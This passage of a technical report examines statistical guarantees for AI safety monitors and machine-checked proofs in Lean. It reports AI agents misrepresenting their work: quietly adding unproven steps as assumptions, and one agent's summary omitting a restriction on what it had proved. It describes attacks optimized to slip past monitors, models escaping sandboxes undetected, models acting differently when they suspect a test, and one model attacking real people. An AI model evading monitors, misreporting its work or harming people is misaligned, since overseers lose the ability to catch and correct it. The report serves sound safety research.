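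The same kind of failure can occur without any delay. Choe and Ramdas tested a *conformal test martingale*, which measures evidence against the hypothesis that a series of observations is random. It is valid only if the decision to stop depends only on a summary of the data. They generated random series of zeros and ones and stopped each after the first five zeros in a row, a rule that uses the data themselves. Over 10,000 simulations, the evidence at the stopping point averaged 1.39, although the hypothesis was true every time.

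They also offer a general repair for anyone who needs a valid expected value and not just a valid alarm. It takes the highest evidence so far, e*, and shrinks it:

adjusted evidence = (e* − 1 − ln e*) / (ln e*)²

The adjusted evidence has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time, even one that uses extra information. But the adjustment greatly reduces the evidence at ordinary thresholds. Evidence of 20 shrinks to 1.8, and the original evidence has to reach about 950 before the adjusted version reaches 20.

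## What is guaranteed for AI safety monitors, and under which assumptions

Most guarantees for monitors of language models avoid the problem of late labels because researchers label a set of cases in advance. They use these cases to choose the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. The guarantee is easy to prove and holds for any monitor, even an inaccurate one. But it requires the labeled cases and the new cases to be exchangeable, and an attacker or a software update can break that assumption.

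### A threshold from 199 dangerous cases

Suppose engineers have 199 examples of dangerous actions, and their monitor gives each one a danger score. They set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, and the monitor raises an alarm for any action that scores at or above it. The monitor misses the nine examples that score below the threshold.

To find the probability that it misses a new dangerous action, add the new score to the old ones and sort all 200. If the new score is among the ten lowest, at most nine old scores are below it, so it falls short of the threshold and the monitor misses it. If it ranks eleventh or higher, at least ten old scores are below it, and the monitor catches it. Exchangeability means that every order of the 200 cases is equally likely, so the new case is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks:

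probability of a miss = 10/200 = 5%

Tied scores can only make a miss less likely. This argument, the basis of *conformal prediction*, doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how well the monitor works. A monitor that assigned scores at random would also miss 5% of dangerous actions, but would raise an alarm on about 95% of harmless ones.

*Conformal risk control* extends the argument to other kinds of error. For misses, it allows any threshold that satisfies

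(misses among the n calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The extra 1 stands for the new case, which might be a miss. With 199 cases and a target of 5%, the rule allows nine misses, as above.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers could draw, but they draw only one and keep its threshold. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the true miss rate of that threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 190. Its mean is 5%, but in one case in ten the miss rate is below 2.8% or above 7.8%. It has a 46% chance of exceeding 5%.

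Engineers who want 95% confidence that their own threshold misses at most 5% of dangerous cases have to lower it to the fifth-lowest of the 199 calibration scores. The true miss rate then exceeds 5% only if fewer than five of the calibration cases fall in the lowest-scoring 5% of all dangerous cases, and the probability of that is 2.7%. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms.

Both versions need a minimum number of dangerous examples, even if the monitor catches all of them:

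| Target miss rate | Cases needed to meet it on average | Cases needed to meet it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The last column matches the bound for a monitor with a perfect test record.

### How calibrated thresholds perform

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues apply both versions to their monitor, which raises an alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any step of a model's output. Each whole output counts as one case. Engineers choose whether to limit the false-alarm rate or the miss rate. Under the first version's theorem, the chosen rate is at most ε on average over calibration sets. Under the second's, it is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

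The printed argument for the second theorem has a gap. It uses a confidence bound that holds with probability 1 − δ for each fixed threshold, but applies it to a threshold chosen from the data. This is the same swap of quantifiers as with the 100 monitors. The conclusion still holds here because moving the threshold in one direction can only increase the error rate. At a borderline threshold, the true rate is exactly ε, and the engineers can choose a worse threshold only if the bound fails at the borderline one.

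The rule for false alarms also has a slip, if read literally. It bases the correction for one new case on the number of all calibration outputs instead of the number of safe ones. With 199 outputs, 49 of them safe, and a target of 5%, the printed rule allows two false alarms, so the average false alarm rate is 3/50, or 6%. The paper's rule for misses uses the right count.

In the experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target. On average, the monitors flagged wrong solutions to mathematics problems about halfway through. How many unsafe outputs they caught depended on the classifier that produced the score. With a classifier trained for the task, they caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset. With Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, they caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations in another, though the false-alarm guarantee still held. Monitors set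 to limit misses instead of false alarms also met their guarantee, but a low miss target led to many false alarms.

A company would usually like to limit both false alarms and misses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, tests each candidate threshold against a limit on each. If no threshold passes, the method returns none. This is useful because engineers then know that the score is too weak for the job or that they have too little data.

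### Sequential tests

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, weigh the evidence after every step of an agent's run. They ask how much more common the scores so far are among failed runs than among successful ones:

M_t = probability of these scores in failed runs / probability of these scores in successful runs

If the engineers knew both probabilities, M_t would be a valid e-process for the hypothesis that the run will succeed. By Ville's inequality, an alarm at 20 would then interrupt at most 5% of successful runs. In practice they have to estimate the ratio, with a classifier that predicts the chance of success, g, from the scores so far. If π is the share of all runs that succeed,

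M_t ≈ (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

Suppose 90% of runs succeed. If the classifier outputs g = 0.3, the evidence is 21 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the correct value is 0.4, the evidence should be only 13.5. Small errors in the classifier can therefore cause false alarms that the theory doesn't account for.

Sadhuka and colleagues address this by replacing the 20 with a threshold taken from data. They set aside some successful runs, record the highest M_t in each, and choose the threshold by rank, much as with the 199 dangerous actions. They state in Proposition 1 that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the chance that a successful run ever triggers an alarm is at most α. This holds however badly the classifier estimates the ratio, as long as the successful runs are independent draws from the distribution on which the monitor will be used.

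On six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than the alternatives. On one dataset, stopping runs that looked likely to fail preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. A failure here means a wrong final answer, and examples of wrong answers are easier to collect than examples of sabotage.

The version that keeps the threshold of 1/α is the clearest case of a monitor guarantee that failed in a published test. Sadhuka and colleagues introduced the method in December 2025. In July 2026, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* reported that this version exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral-7B, a small language model. This result doesn't contradict Ville's inequality, which doesn't cover estimated ratios. The version with a calibrated threshold stayed within its limits in the same tests.

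The two papers also disagree about misses. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* says that such sequential tests can limit only false alarms, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses can limit misses. They seem to be right, because their Proposition 1 works equally well when the calibration data are failed runs.

### A probabilistic model of the agent

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) model what the agent is likely to do next instead of calibrating a score. They describe each situation by a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. They then count how often one situation follows another in recorded runs. In their example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next situation 31 of those times, a probability of about 17%. A standard program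 then calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe situation. If the program returns 86% and the company requires 90%, the monitor intervenes.

Under their Theorem 3.4, the calculated probability is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of observations required is proportional to B², where B measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can grow over a long run. For ten situations with two equally likely successors each, and with ε and δ both 5%, the formula requires about 1,400 visits to every situation if B is 1. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues estimate that B is between 10 million and 100 million for self-driving cars, which raises the requirement to more than 10^17 visits.

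For driving, they therefore use a weaker guarantee that covers one safety property at a time. The 30 runs they collected per scenario are too few even for that, and they say this number is well below what formal certification requires. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, 30 independent runs determine a probability only to within 25 percentage points at 95% confidence, and getting within 5 points would take 738 runs.

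The theorem also assumes that the next situation depends only on the current one. If the list of facts leaves out how long the stove has been on, the model gives the same risk of fire after one minute as after an hour, even with more data.

ProbGuard can still be useful without a certificate. In simulated driving, it warned of every violation in advance, by up to 15.8 seconds at a setting that caused no false alarms. For household robots run by a small language model, it reduced unsafe behavior by 65% while keeping 80% of the completed tasks. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (August 2026) lists it as the only study in its collection that expresses safety in probabilities.

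### Bounds from the most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove a bound that doesn't need exchangeability. Their safeguard starts with many theories of how the world works and a prior probability for each, then updates the probabilities as data arrive. Before each action, it takes the highest risk of harm that any plausible theory predicts. To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by probability and keeps those that have at least a share α of the combined probability of themselves and all higher-ranked theories. For example:

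| Theory | Current probability | Share for the test against α | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 9.1% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 60% |

If α is 5%, the safeguard drops theory C and the bound is 2%. If α is 0.5%, it keeps C and the bound is 60%. The ordinary average over the three theories is 0.87%.

By Proposition 4.5, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the bound, at any time and for any action. The proof uses Ville's inequality, as the sequential tests do. If the true theory generates the data, one divided by its current probability is a supermartingale, so the theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. Unless that happens, it stays above α and the theory stays on the list.

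The true theory must be on the list from the start, a demanding assumption. If its prior probability is one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below 5 in 100 million. The safeguard then keeps nearly every theory that the data haven't practically ruled out, and blocks any action that is dangerous according to one of them.

Bengio and colleagues' experiment shows how restrictive this can be. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions in a simple game, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so 95% confidence required an α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the ordinary average, which has no such guarantee.

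For real AI systems, nobody yet knows how to calculate these probabilities efficiently or how to allow for errors in a neural network that approximates them. Bengio and colleagues also point out that "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" are different theories that fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. The difference would matter a great deal if an agent could tamper with the records.

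### What breaks exchangeability

Calibrated thresholds are the most practical of these guarantees, but their main assumption depends on what counts as a case. Actions within one run tend to resemble each other, as do prompts from one template, so 199 actions from ten runs amount to far fewer than 199 independent cases. The unit also changes the false-alarm rate. A rate of 1% per action means a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 100 independent actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) therefore includes the unit of alarm in its audit of monitors that read a model's internal activity.

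The rank argument assumes that a new case is as likely to score high as any old one. Attackers deliberately break this assumption by looking for actions that score low. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. A monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed 0.2–0.5% of successful harmful actions when the researchers prepared the attacks in a standard way, and up to 23% when they optimized the attacks. The monitor, the agent and the 30 tasks stayed the same. A threshold calibrated on the standard attacks could thus have had a valid guarantee of a 0.5% miss rate, but a miss rate of 23% on the optimized attacks, which is 46 times as high. The study covers a single monitor that is no longer in use, so other monitors may do better or worse.

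Updates to the agent have a similar effect, even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose 20 of the 199 dangerous examples score just above the threshold, and a new version of the agent explains its actions more briefly, which lowers every score slightly. The monitor would then miss 29 examples (15%) instead of nine. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines which conformal guarantees remain valid when the deployed configuration differs from the calibrated one.

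How often a model escapes a sandbox undetected can differ greatly between model generations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, gives the figures. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, where the monitor saw only the model's actions, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. This excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. Some of the increase may come from greater skill at escaping rather than at avoiding alarms. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

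*Rare dangers* are a problem even when exchangeability holds. Suppose that 190 of the 199 examples involve stolen data and nine involve sabotage of a power grid. If the nine sabotage cases have the lowest scores, the threshold lands just above them, and the monitor misses all nine while still meeting its 5% target. The guarantee covers the average over all dangers, and *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) notes that such an average doesn't automatically limit how serious the errors are. The engineers could calibrate separately for sabotage, but with nine examples the lowest average miss rate they could guarantee is 10%.

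### Models that suspect a test

Engineers usually collect dangerous examples in tests, because they can't wait for real disasters. The guarantee then applies to deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. AISI's results cast doubt on that. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If the 199 calibration cases came from such a test, only about eight would be from runs where it didn't. The threshold allows nine misses, so the monitor could miss all eight and still meet its target. The calibration would provide almost no evidence of how well the monitor works when the model doesn't consider whether it is being evaluated.

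That is a worst case, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting any differently. But there is some evidence that behavior does change. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which matters for any monitor that reads the reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than expected.

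In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures from an audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, there were signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behavior. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether a monitor's miss rate should be higher or lower in deployment than in the test.

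The opposite mistake also occurs. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. Dangerous examples from tests are therefore still worth collecting, but no theorem establishes that they are exchangeable with dangerous actions in deployment.

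### What it costs to relax the assumption

One response is *weighted calibration*, which gives more weight to examples that are more typical of deployment. Suppose 19 of the 199 calibration examples resemble current attacks, and such attacks are ten times as common relative to other cases in deployment as in the calibration set. Each of the 19 gets a weight of 10, and each of the other 180 gets a weight of 1. If the new case is also a current attack, the total weight is 190 + 180 + 10 = 380, and 5% of that is 19. The new case takes up 10 of the 19, leaving 9, so the threshold may miss up to nine ordinary examples but none of the current attacks, which have a weight of 10 each.

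Reweighting the calibration examples restores the 5% guarantee if the weights are correct. But estimating the weights requires knowing what attackers are doing now. By the usual formula, the uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size from 199 to about 66. Reweighting can't help with kinds of attack that the calibration set doesn't contain.

*Worst-case bounds* require less knowledge about deployment. If no kind of dangerous case is more than ten times as common in deployment as in calibration, the miss rate can be at most ten times as high, so engineers have to aim for 0.5% in calibration to guarantee 5% in deployment. This is just possible with 199 dangerous examples, because setting the threshold at their lowest score gives an average miss rate of 1/200. But the monitor then raises an alarm at anything that scores as high as the least suspicious dangerous example, which may include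 much of the agent's ordinary work. A factor of ten would also have been too small for AISI's study, where the miss rate rose at least 46-fold.

With *continual recalibration*, the engineers keep adjusting the threshold as they learn about new cases. For instance, they could lower it by 19 points after every miss and raise it by 1 point after every dangerous action the monitor catches. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold starts in that range, the monitor can't miss more than 55 of any 1,000 dangerous actions. More misses than that would push the threshold below zero, where the monitor raises an alarm at everything. The argument involves no probability, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every case. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a general theory of this kind, which controls long-run risk without assumptions about how the data arise.

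The rule works only if someone eventually discovers every miss, and a successful attack may go unnoticed. It also limits only the total number of misses, so the 55 misses could include the worst attack of the year. Other methods for continuous use again assume some stability. For example, a theorem in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) requires that safe settings stay safe within each period of use, but a new kind of attack could suddenly make them unsafe.

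A company can also count the unsafe events that get through and raise an alarm when there are too many. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyzes a sequential test that does this. The test's limit on false alarms holds even if tasks aren't independent, as long as the chance of an unsafe event in normal use never exceeds a known rate. The test also limits the harm an attacker can do before the alarm, but that limit grows with the square root of the number of tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, with a normal rate of 1% and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the harm limit allows at least 120 unsafe events on top of the 100 the company expects.

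## Checking the proofs by machine

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* has a gap in one proof and a slip in one rule, both easy to miss. A proof assistant would have caught both if someone had translated the paper into its language. According to She and Wang, translating a single statistics paper can take an expert weeks. AI agents can now do much of that work in a few hours, so it is realistic to ask for a machine-checked proof before relying on a monitor.

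### From a statement to the kernel's verdict

Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, introduce Lean to engineers with a theorem that fits on one line:

example (ρ : ℝ) (h : ρ < 1) : 0 < 1 - ρ := by linarith

The brackets contain the assumptions. The first is that ρ is a real number, and the second, named h, is that ρ is less than 1. The conclusion comes after the brackets, and the proof comes after "by". If ρ is a monitor's miss rate, the theorem means that any monitor with a miss rate below 1 must catch something.

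Here the proof is a single command, linarith, which looks for a derivation from linear inequalities. The kernel checks the detailed proof that linarith produces, so it doesn't matter whether linarith has a bug or an AI model wrote the proof.

People writing a proof in Lean can fill a missing step with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. Anyone can later have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. A finished proof needs at most three standard axioms, and a leftover "sorry" shows up as an extra one.

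An author can also add a result as a named hypothesis instead of proving it. This is legitimate if readers can see the hypothesis and judge it. But Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, warn that AI agents misuse this option. An agent that can't prove a step may quietly add it to the theorem's assumptions, and the file still compiles without any placeholder. In the extreme case, a theorem about a monitor could assume that the miss rate is at most 5% and then conclude the same thing. Wei and colleagues use a separate agent to match every hypothesis to a passage in the source text. If no passage matches, the agent has to justify the hypothesis as a technical requirement of Lean or reject it.

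Mejari and colleagues also formalized a lemma from Lennart Ljung's 1999 textbook on system identification, about recovering random noise from a filtered signal. Take the filter

v(t) = e(t) − ½ e(t−1)

where e is the noise and v is the signal that an engineer observes. The lemma recovers the noise with the formula

e(t) = v(t) + ½ v(t−1) + ¼ v(t−2) + …

Ljung's proof rearranges an infinite double sum, and Lean requires a justification for this step. Mejari and colleagues then found a noise sequence for which the rearrangement fails. In their example, each value of e is half the previous one, so v is always zero and the formula gives zero instead of e(t). Random noise has no chance of following this pattern exactly, so engineers would not notice the failure in practice. The lemma is therefore true with probability 1, although its wording suggests that it holds for every sequence.

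### How KAPPA divides the work

She and Wang's software, KAPPA, organizes a team of Claude models to carry out this kind of check on a whole paper. Each numbered result goes through four stages:

1. A *drafter* writes the statement in Lean and lists the steps of the paper's proof, with a placeholder for each.
2. Another agent, the *gate*, compares the draft with the paper. If they match, KAPPA records a digital fingerprint of the statement, so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
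3. A *prover* replaces the placeholders, following the paper's own argument. If the paper gives no valid reason for a step, the prover leaves a gap and continues.
4. An *auditor* recompiles everything, compares the fingerprints, and lists the axioms and hypotheses that the proof uses.

If a step fails, an *issue checker* investigates and looks for a counterexample, and another agent reviews the finding before KAPPA records it. No agent reviews its own work. The prover has to follow the paper's proof because a different proof of a true theorem would not show whether the printed one works.

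The gate's task is harder than it sounds. One test paper claims that there is a constant C for which p(1 − p)/n ≤ C/n for every n. If a draft let C depend on n, the claim would be trivial. The drafter got this right. For another paper, the gate rejected a draft that assumed a false version of a cited result. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so Lean would have accepted a proof that established nothing.

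KAPPA gives each result one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified unconditionally | Lean accepts the paper's proof of the full statement |
| Verified conditionally | Lean accepts the proof if certain listed inputs hold, such as a theorem the paper cites |
| Issue recorded | A second agent has confirmed a problem in the statement or its proof |
| Unfinished | No conclusion yet, for instance because Lean's library lacks a definition; this doesn't count against the paper |

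### A blind test on three published papers

She and Wang tested KAPPA on the uncorrected versions of three papers that have public corrections. The agents had no network access and could not open the answer keys. A script later searched the records of all test runs for attempts to reach the answers and found none.

Two of the three papers are Henzi and Ziegel's on comparing forecasters and Arab, Lando and Oliveira's on heavy-tailed distributions. The third, by Livingstone and colleagues (2019), is about Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a popular method for drawing random samples from a complicated distribution.

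| Paper | Results checked | Published error | Problems not in the correction | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henzi and Ziegel | 5 | False statement | 2 | 130 minutes, $36.36 |
| Arab, Lando and Oliveira | 12 | Gap in the proof of a true theorem | 7 | 171 minutes, $65.24 |
| Livingstone and colleagues | 6 | Gap in the proof of a true result | 0 | 154 minutes, $36.37 |

KAPPA found all three published errors, each at the step identified in its correction. In Henzi and Ziegel's paper, that step was the false claim about stopping times. The average cost was about $6 per result.

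The error in the second paper resembles the one in the proof for Adam. At one step, Arab and colleagues need a lower bound on a probability. They drop a term that is never positive, which makes the expression larger, and treat what remains as a lower bound. For one distribution, this bound is 5/3, but a probability cannot exceed 1. KAPPA also suggested a repair, which She and Wang checked by hand and found to be shorter than the published one.

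In the third paper, a corollary covers a family of distributions with a parameter β above 2, and its proof cites a theorem with several conditions. One condition compares slopes at two points, one twice as far from the center as the other. KAPPA proved in Lean that this condition fails for β between 2 and about 2.585 and holds from there on. The correction by Livingstone and colleagues, posted in September 2026, gives the same range and restores the result by comparing points whose distances from the center differ by a factor of three.

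She and Wang confirmed all nine additional problems by hand. Most involve a missing condition for an edge case of a definition. For example, Henzi and Ziegel state in one proof that the evidence after a lost bet is strictly between 0 and 1. It can be exactly 0, because the theorem lets the analyst stake everything, but the theorem is still true.

KAPPA can also recheck revised papers. Rechecking each of the three corrected versions took 54 to 88 minutes and cost $15 to $31.

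### The same model without KAPPA

She and Wang also gave the three papers directly to Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger of the two models in KAPPA. It worked once as an agent with access to Lean and once as a chat without tools. Across the 23 results, the three approaches compare as follows:

| | KAPPA | Agent with Lean | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Full statement proved in Lean without conditions | 15 | 12 | 0 |
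| Hidden assumption, narrower statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

All three approaches found every published error. The differences in the first row come entirely from a few missing conditions in the second paper, so they are weak evidence that KAPPA is better at finding mistakes.

The last row matters more to someone relying on the answer. The agent reported that it had proved one of Henzi and Ziegel's theorems, but its Lean file covers only the case in which A's forecast is lower than B's. The agent's summary omitted this restriction, which She and Wang found only by reading every file. KAPPA listed every assumption behind its verdicts, but the agent proved some cited results that KAPPA only listed as conditions, including four of six in the third paper.

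The perfect score of 23 has several weaknesses. She and Wang chose papers that had a known error and used mathematics that Mathlib, Lean's main library, could mostly express. In the third paper, they checked only the results around the known error. Claude agents did the grading under written rules, and She and Wang checked it. The answer keys contained the published errors and the ones She and Wang had confirmed, so an unpublished error that every approach missed would not have lowered any score.

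The models' training data run to June 2026, so they may also have seen two of the corrections. The third appeared later. Memory can't easily explain the additional problems either, although the journal version of the second paper had already fixed two of them.

Even if the 23 results were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/23), or about 12%, by the formula for a monitor with a perfect record. She and Wang say their tests are too small to estimate error rates. They also tested KAPPA on four short papers they had written with known flaws, and 17 of its 19 verdicts matched an answer they had decided in advance to accept.

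KAPPA's written reports are less reliable than its verdicts. A fact-checking agent found between 9 and 25 problems in the first draft of every report, including suggested corrections that no reviewer had made. The Lean files are therefore more trustworthy than the explanations that come with them.

Checking proofs by machine is quickly getting cheaper. On a small benchmark with three results, an early version of KAPPA cost about $68 per run. A redesign cut this to about $16, and the October 2026 version, which used newer models, cost about $4. All of these runs reached the right verdicts.

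### Letting the authors decide

KAPPA leaves repairs to the authors, but some faults can't be classified without the authors' help. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system in which the authors choose the intended reading whenever the text leaves a statement with several plausible ones. They also decide on any repair that would substantially change a main result. They see each question in ordinary mathematical language, so they don't need to know Lean.

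Its developers used it on three of their own papers. All 12 results in the first were provable as printed, but 5 of 7 in the second and 15 of 29 in the third needed revision, for a total of 20 out of 48 (42%). Three papers from one group are too few to estimate how common such faults are in general, though the developers had good reason to get their own theorems right.

The second paper estimates the effect of a treatment when unobserved noise is extremely large, and its central formula was false as stated. In a simplified form of the counterexample, a coin flip determines who gets treated, and the noise W exceeds any level w above 1 with probability 1/w³. Everyone's outcome is zero without treatment. With treatment, the outcome is W for those selected, and for the others it would be a different quantity that has the same distribution as W but is small whenever W is large.

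The two groups then have the same distribution of possible outcomes, as the paper assumes. When W exceeds a high level t, its average is 1.5t. In units of t, the effect is therefore about 1.5 for half of the people and about 0 for the other half, or 0.75 on average. The formula uses only the outcomes of people who got the treatment, so it gives 1.5. The authors accepted a repair that adds several conditions, including one that rules out this link between the noise and the treatment.

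The system also made 94 interpretations explicit and sent the authors questions about four more points. One was whether a constant in the assumptions may depend on the sample size, which only the authors could answer. The final Lean version of the seven results has about 26,000 lines, or roughly 3,700 per result. It still assumes one rate from another paper.

### What Lean's libraries cover

A formal proof takes much less work if the library already contains the mathematics it needs. Mathlib has conditional expectation, independence and martingales. It also has stopping times and the other basic definitions for processes that unfold over time, according to *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean*.

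Other libraries build on Mathlib. *StatsMLlib* contains Hoeffding's inequality, several sharper inequalities related to it, and bounds on how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. *AI4SLT* (2026) supplies more of the theory behind such bounds, and Wei and colleagues cover the behavior of estimators in large samples. Some researchers now publish Lean proofs with ordinary machine learning papers. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) verified the two main theorems of *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* in Lean and put links to the code in the margin.

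The Mathlib version that KAPPA uses still has gaps. For example, it lacks the Brownian bridge, a random curve used in a standard test of whether data fit a distribution. For one of She and Wang's test papers, KAPPA instead listed the properties that define such a curve and proved the theorem for anything that has them. Someone then has to confirm that such a curve exists, because otherwise the theorem doesn't apply to anything.

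SampCert, an open-source library written in Lean, contains executable programs that generate the noise for differential privacy, using versions of the Laplace and Gaussian distributions that produce only whole numbers. Its proofs establish that each program produces every value with exactly the right probability and that the noise provides the stated privacy. Because the programs avoid floating-point arithmetic, they don't have the leaks that Mironov and Tumult Labs described.

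With exact sampling, for example, a program that can only flip fair coins can produce an event with a probability of exactly 1/3. It flips two coins and starts again if both land tails. The other three outcomes are equally likely, so each ends up with probability 1/3, with no rounding. A proof that this program is correct also has to show that it stops with probability 1.

A verified noise generator supports a privacy guarantee only if the rest of the program requests the right amount of noise. The training code for Backpropagation Clipping requested noise that was 4,096 times too small, and even a perfect generator would have supplied that amount.

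### Three theorems behind monitor guarantees

Most guarantees for monitors depend on the rank argument, Ville's inequality or the exact binomial bound.

The *rank argument* takes only a few lines on paper. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses it to choose which claims in a language model's answer to keep. Researchers have formalized parts of the argument. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) has a Lean project with 78 listed declarations, but Lean checks only the algebra of its coverage theorem. The project assumes exchangeability and another probabilistic step as named hypotheses. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) formalizes results for quantities with finitely many possible values, starting from a known inequality for weighted calibration.

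A much larger project, *Exchangeability*, proves de Finetti's theorem, which characterizes infinite exchangeable sequences. It took almost three months and about 43,500 lines, with help from Claude and GPT models. The rank argument doesn't need that theorem. For 199 dangerous cases and one new one, it uses the non-probabilistic fact that at most ten of the 200 scores can have fewer than ten others at or below them. Beyond that, it needs only the definition of exchangeability and the rule that expected values add up, which Mathlib has. Judging by KAPPA's costs, an AI agent could probably formalize the whole argument for tens of dollars or less.

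Ville's inequality is closer to being checked by machine. *SCARCE* (2026) derives it in a few lines from the optional stopping theorem, the formal version of the argument about a gambler in a fair game. That theorem is already in Mathlib, as part of a project of about 9,200 lines.

Robert Sneiderman has since built Ville's inequality into a Lean library, *FormalSLT*. In June 2026, Sneiderman's *Formal Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* (2026) had 33,427 lines but listed stopping theorems for e-processes among the things it did not prove. By November the library included e-processes, bounds based on Ville's inequality, and confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at the data. The new material therefore took at most about five months, alongside much other work. According to the documentation, the library doesn't verify a complete machine learning system, and its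 main result for adaptive processes doesn't bound the risk in future deployment.

The *exact binomial bound* turns 300 dangerous cases without a miss into a miss rate of at most 0.99%. StatsMLlib doesn't list it among its main results, though a proof may exist elsewhere. Wei and colleagues mention a sampling bound of a similar kind in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Hoeffding's inequality, which StatsMLlib does include, is a poor substitute when failures are rare. For 300 cases without a miss, it gives

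√(ln 20 / 600) ≈ 7.1%

Hoeffding's inequality requires almost 15,000 cases without a miss to bring the limit on the miss rate down to 1%, while the exact bound requires 299. With 299 cases, a company that used only the ready-made theorem would have a correct guarantee, but its limit would be about 7% instead of 1%.

The exact bound for a perfect record would be easy to formalize, because its proof only requires multiplying 300 probabilities and comparing the product with 5%.

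For a test with some misses, we also need to prove that a higher miss rate p makes a low count of misses less likely. We can assign each case a random number between 0 and 1 and count the case as missed if its number is below p, so raising p can only add misses. A single miss in 300 cases then gives a limit of about 1.6%. The same binomial calculations would also cover the stricter threshold that engineers use when they want 95% confidence in their own calibration set.

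### Guarantees that remain out of reach

It should be possible to formalize some of the more elaborate guarantees too. The proof for the rule that lowers a monitor's threshold after every miss needs only arithmetic, and the bound by Bengio and colleagues follows from Ville's inequality. But a formal proof would still assume the conditions that each guarantee depends on, and for many monitors nobody knows how to prove that those conditions hold.

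One example is the fixed-threshold version of the sequential test by Sadhuka and colleagues. It is valid only if a trained classifier estimates the evidence perfectly, and no theorem shows that a classifier does.

A guarantee can quickly become useless once it allows for small errors in an assumption. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) analyzes a rule for deciding when an AI system's output is good enough to release. The paper allows the probability of any event at each step to differ from its calibrated value by up to ε. If one step can multiply the evidence by at most M, the expected multiplier for that step can then be as high as 1 + Mε instead of 1.

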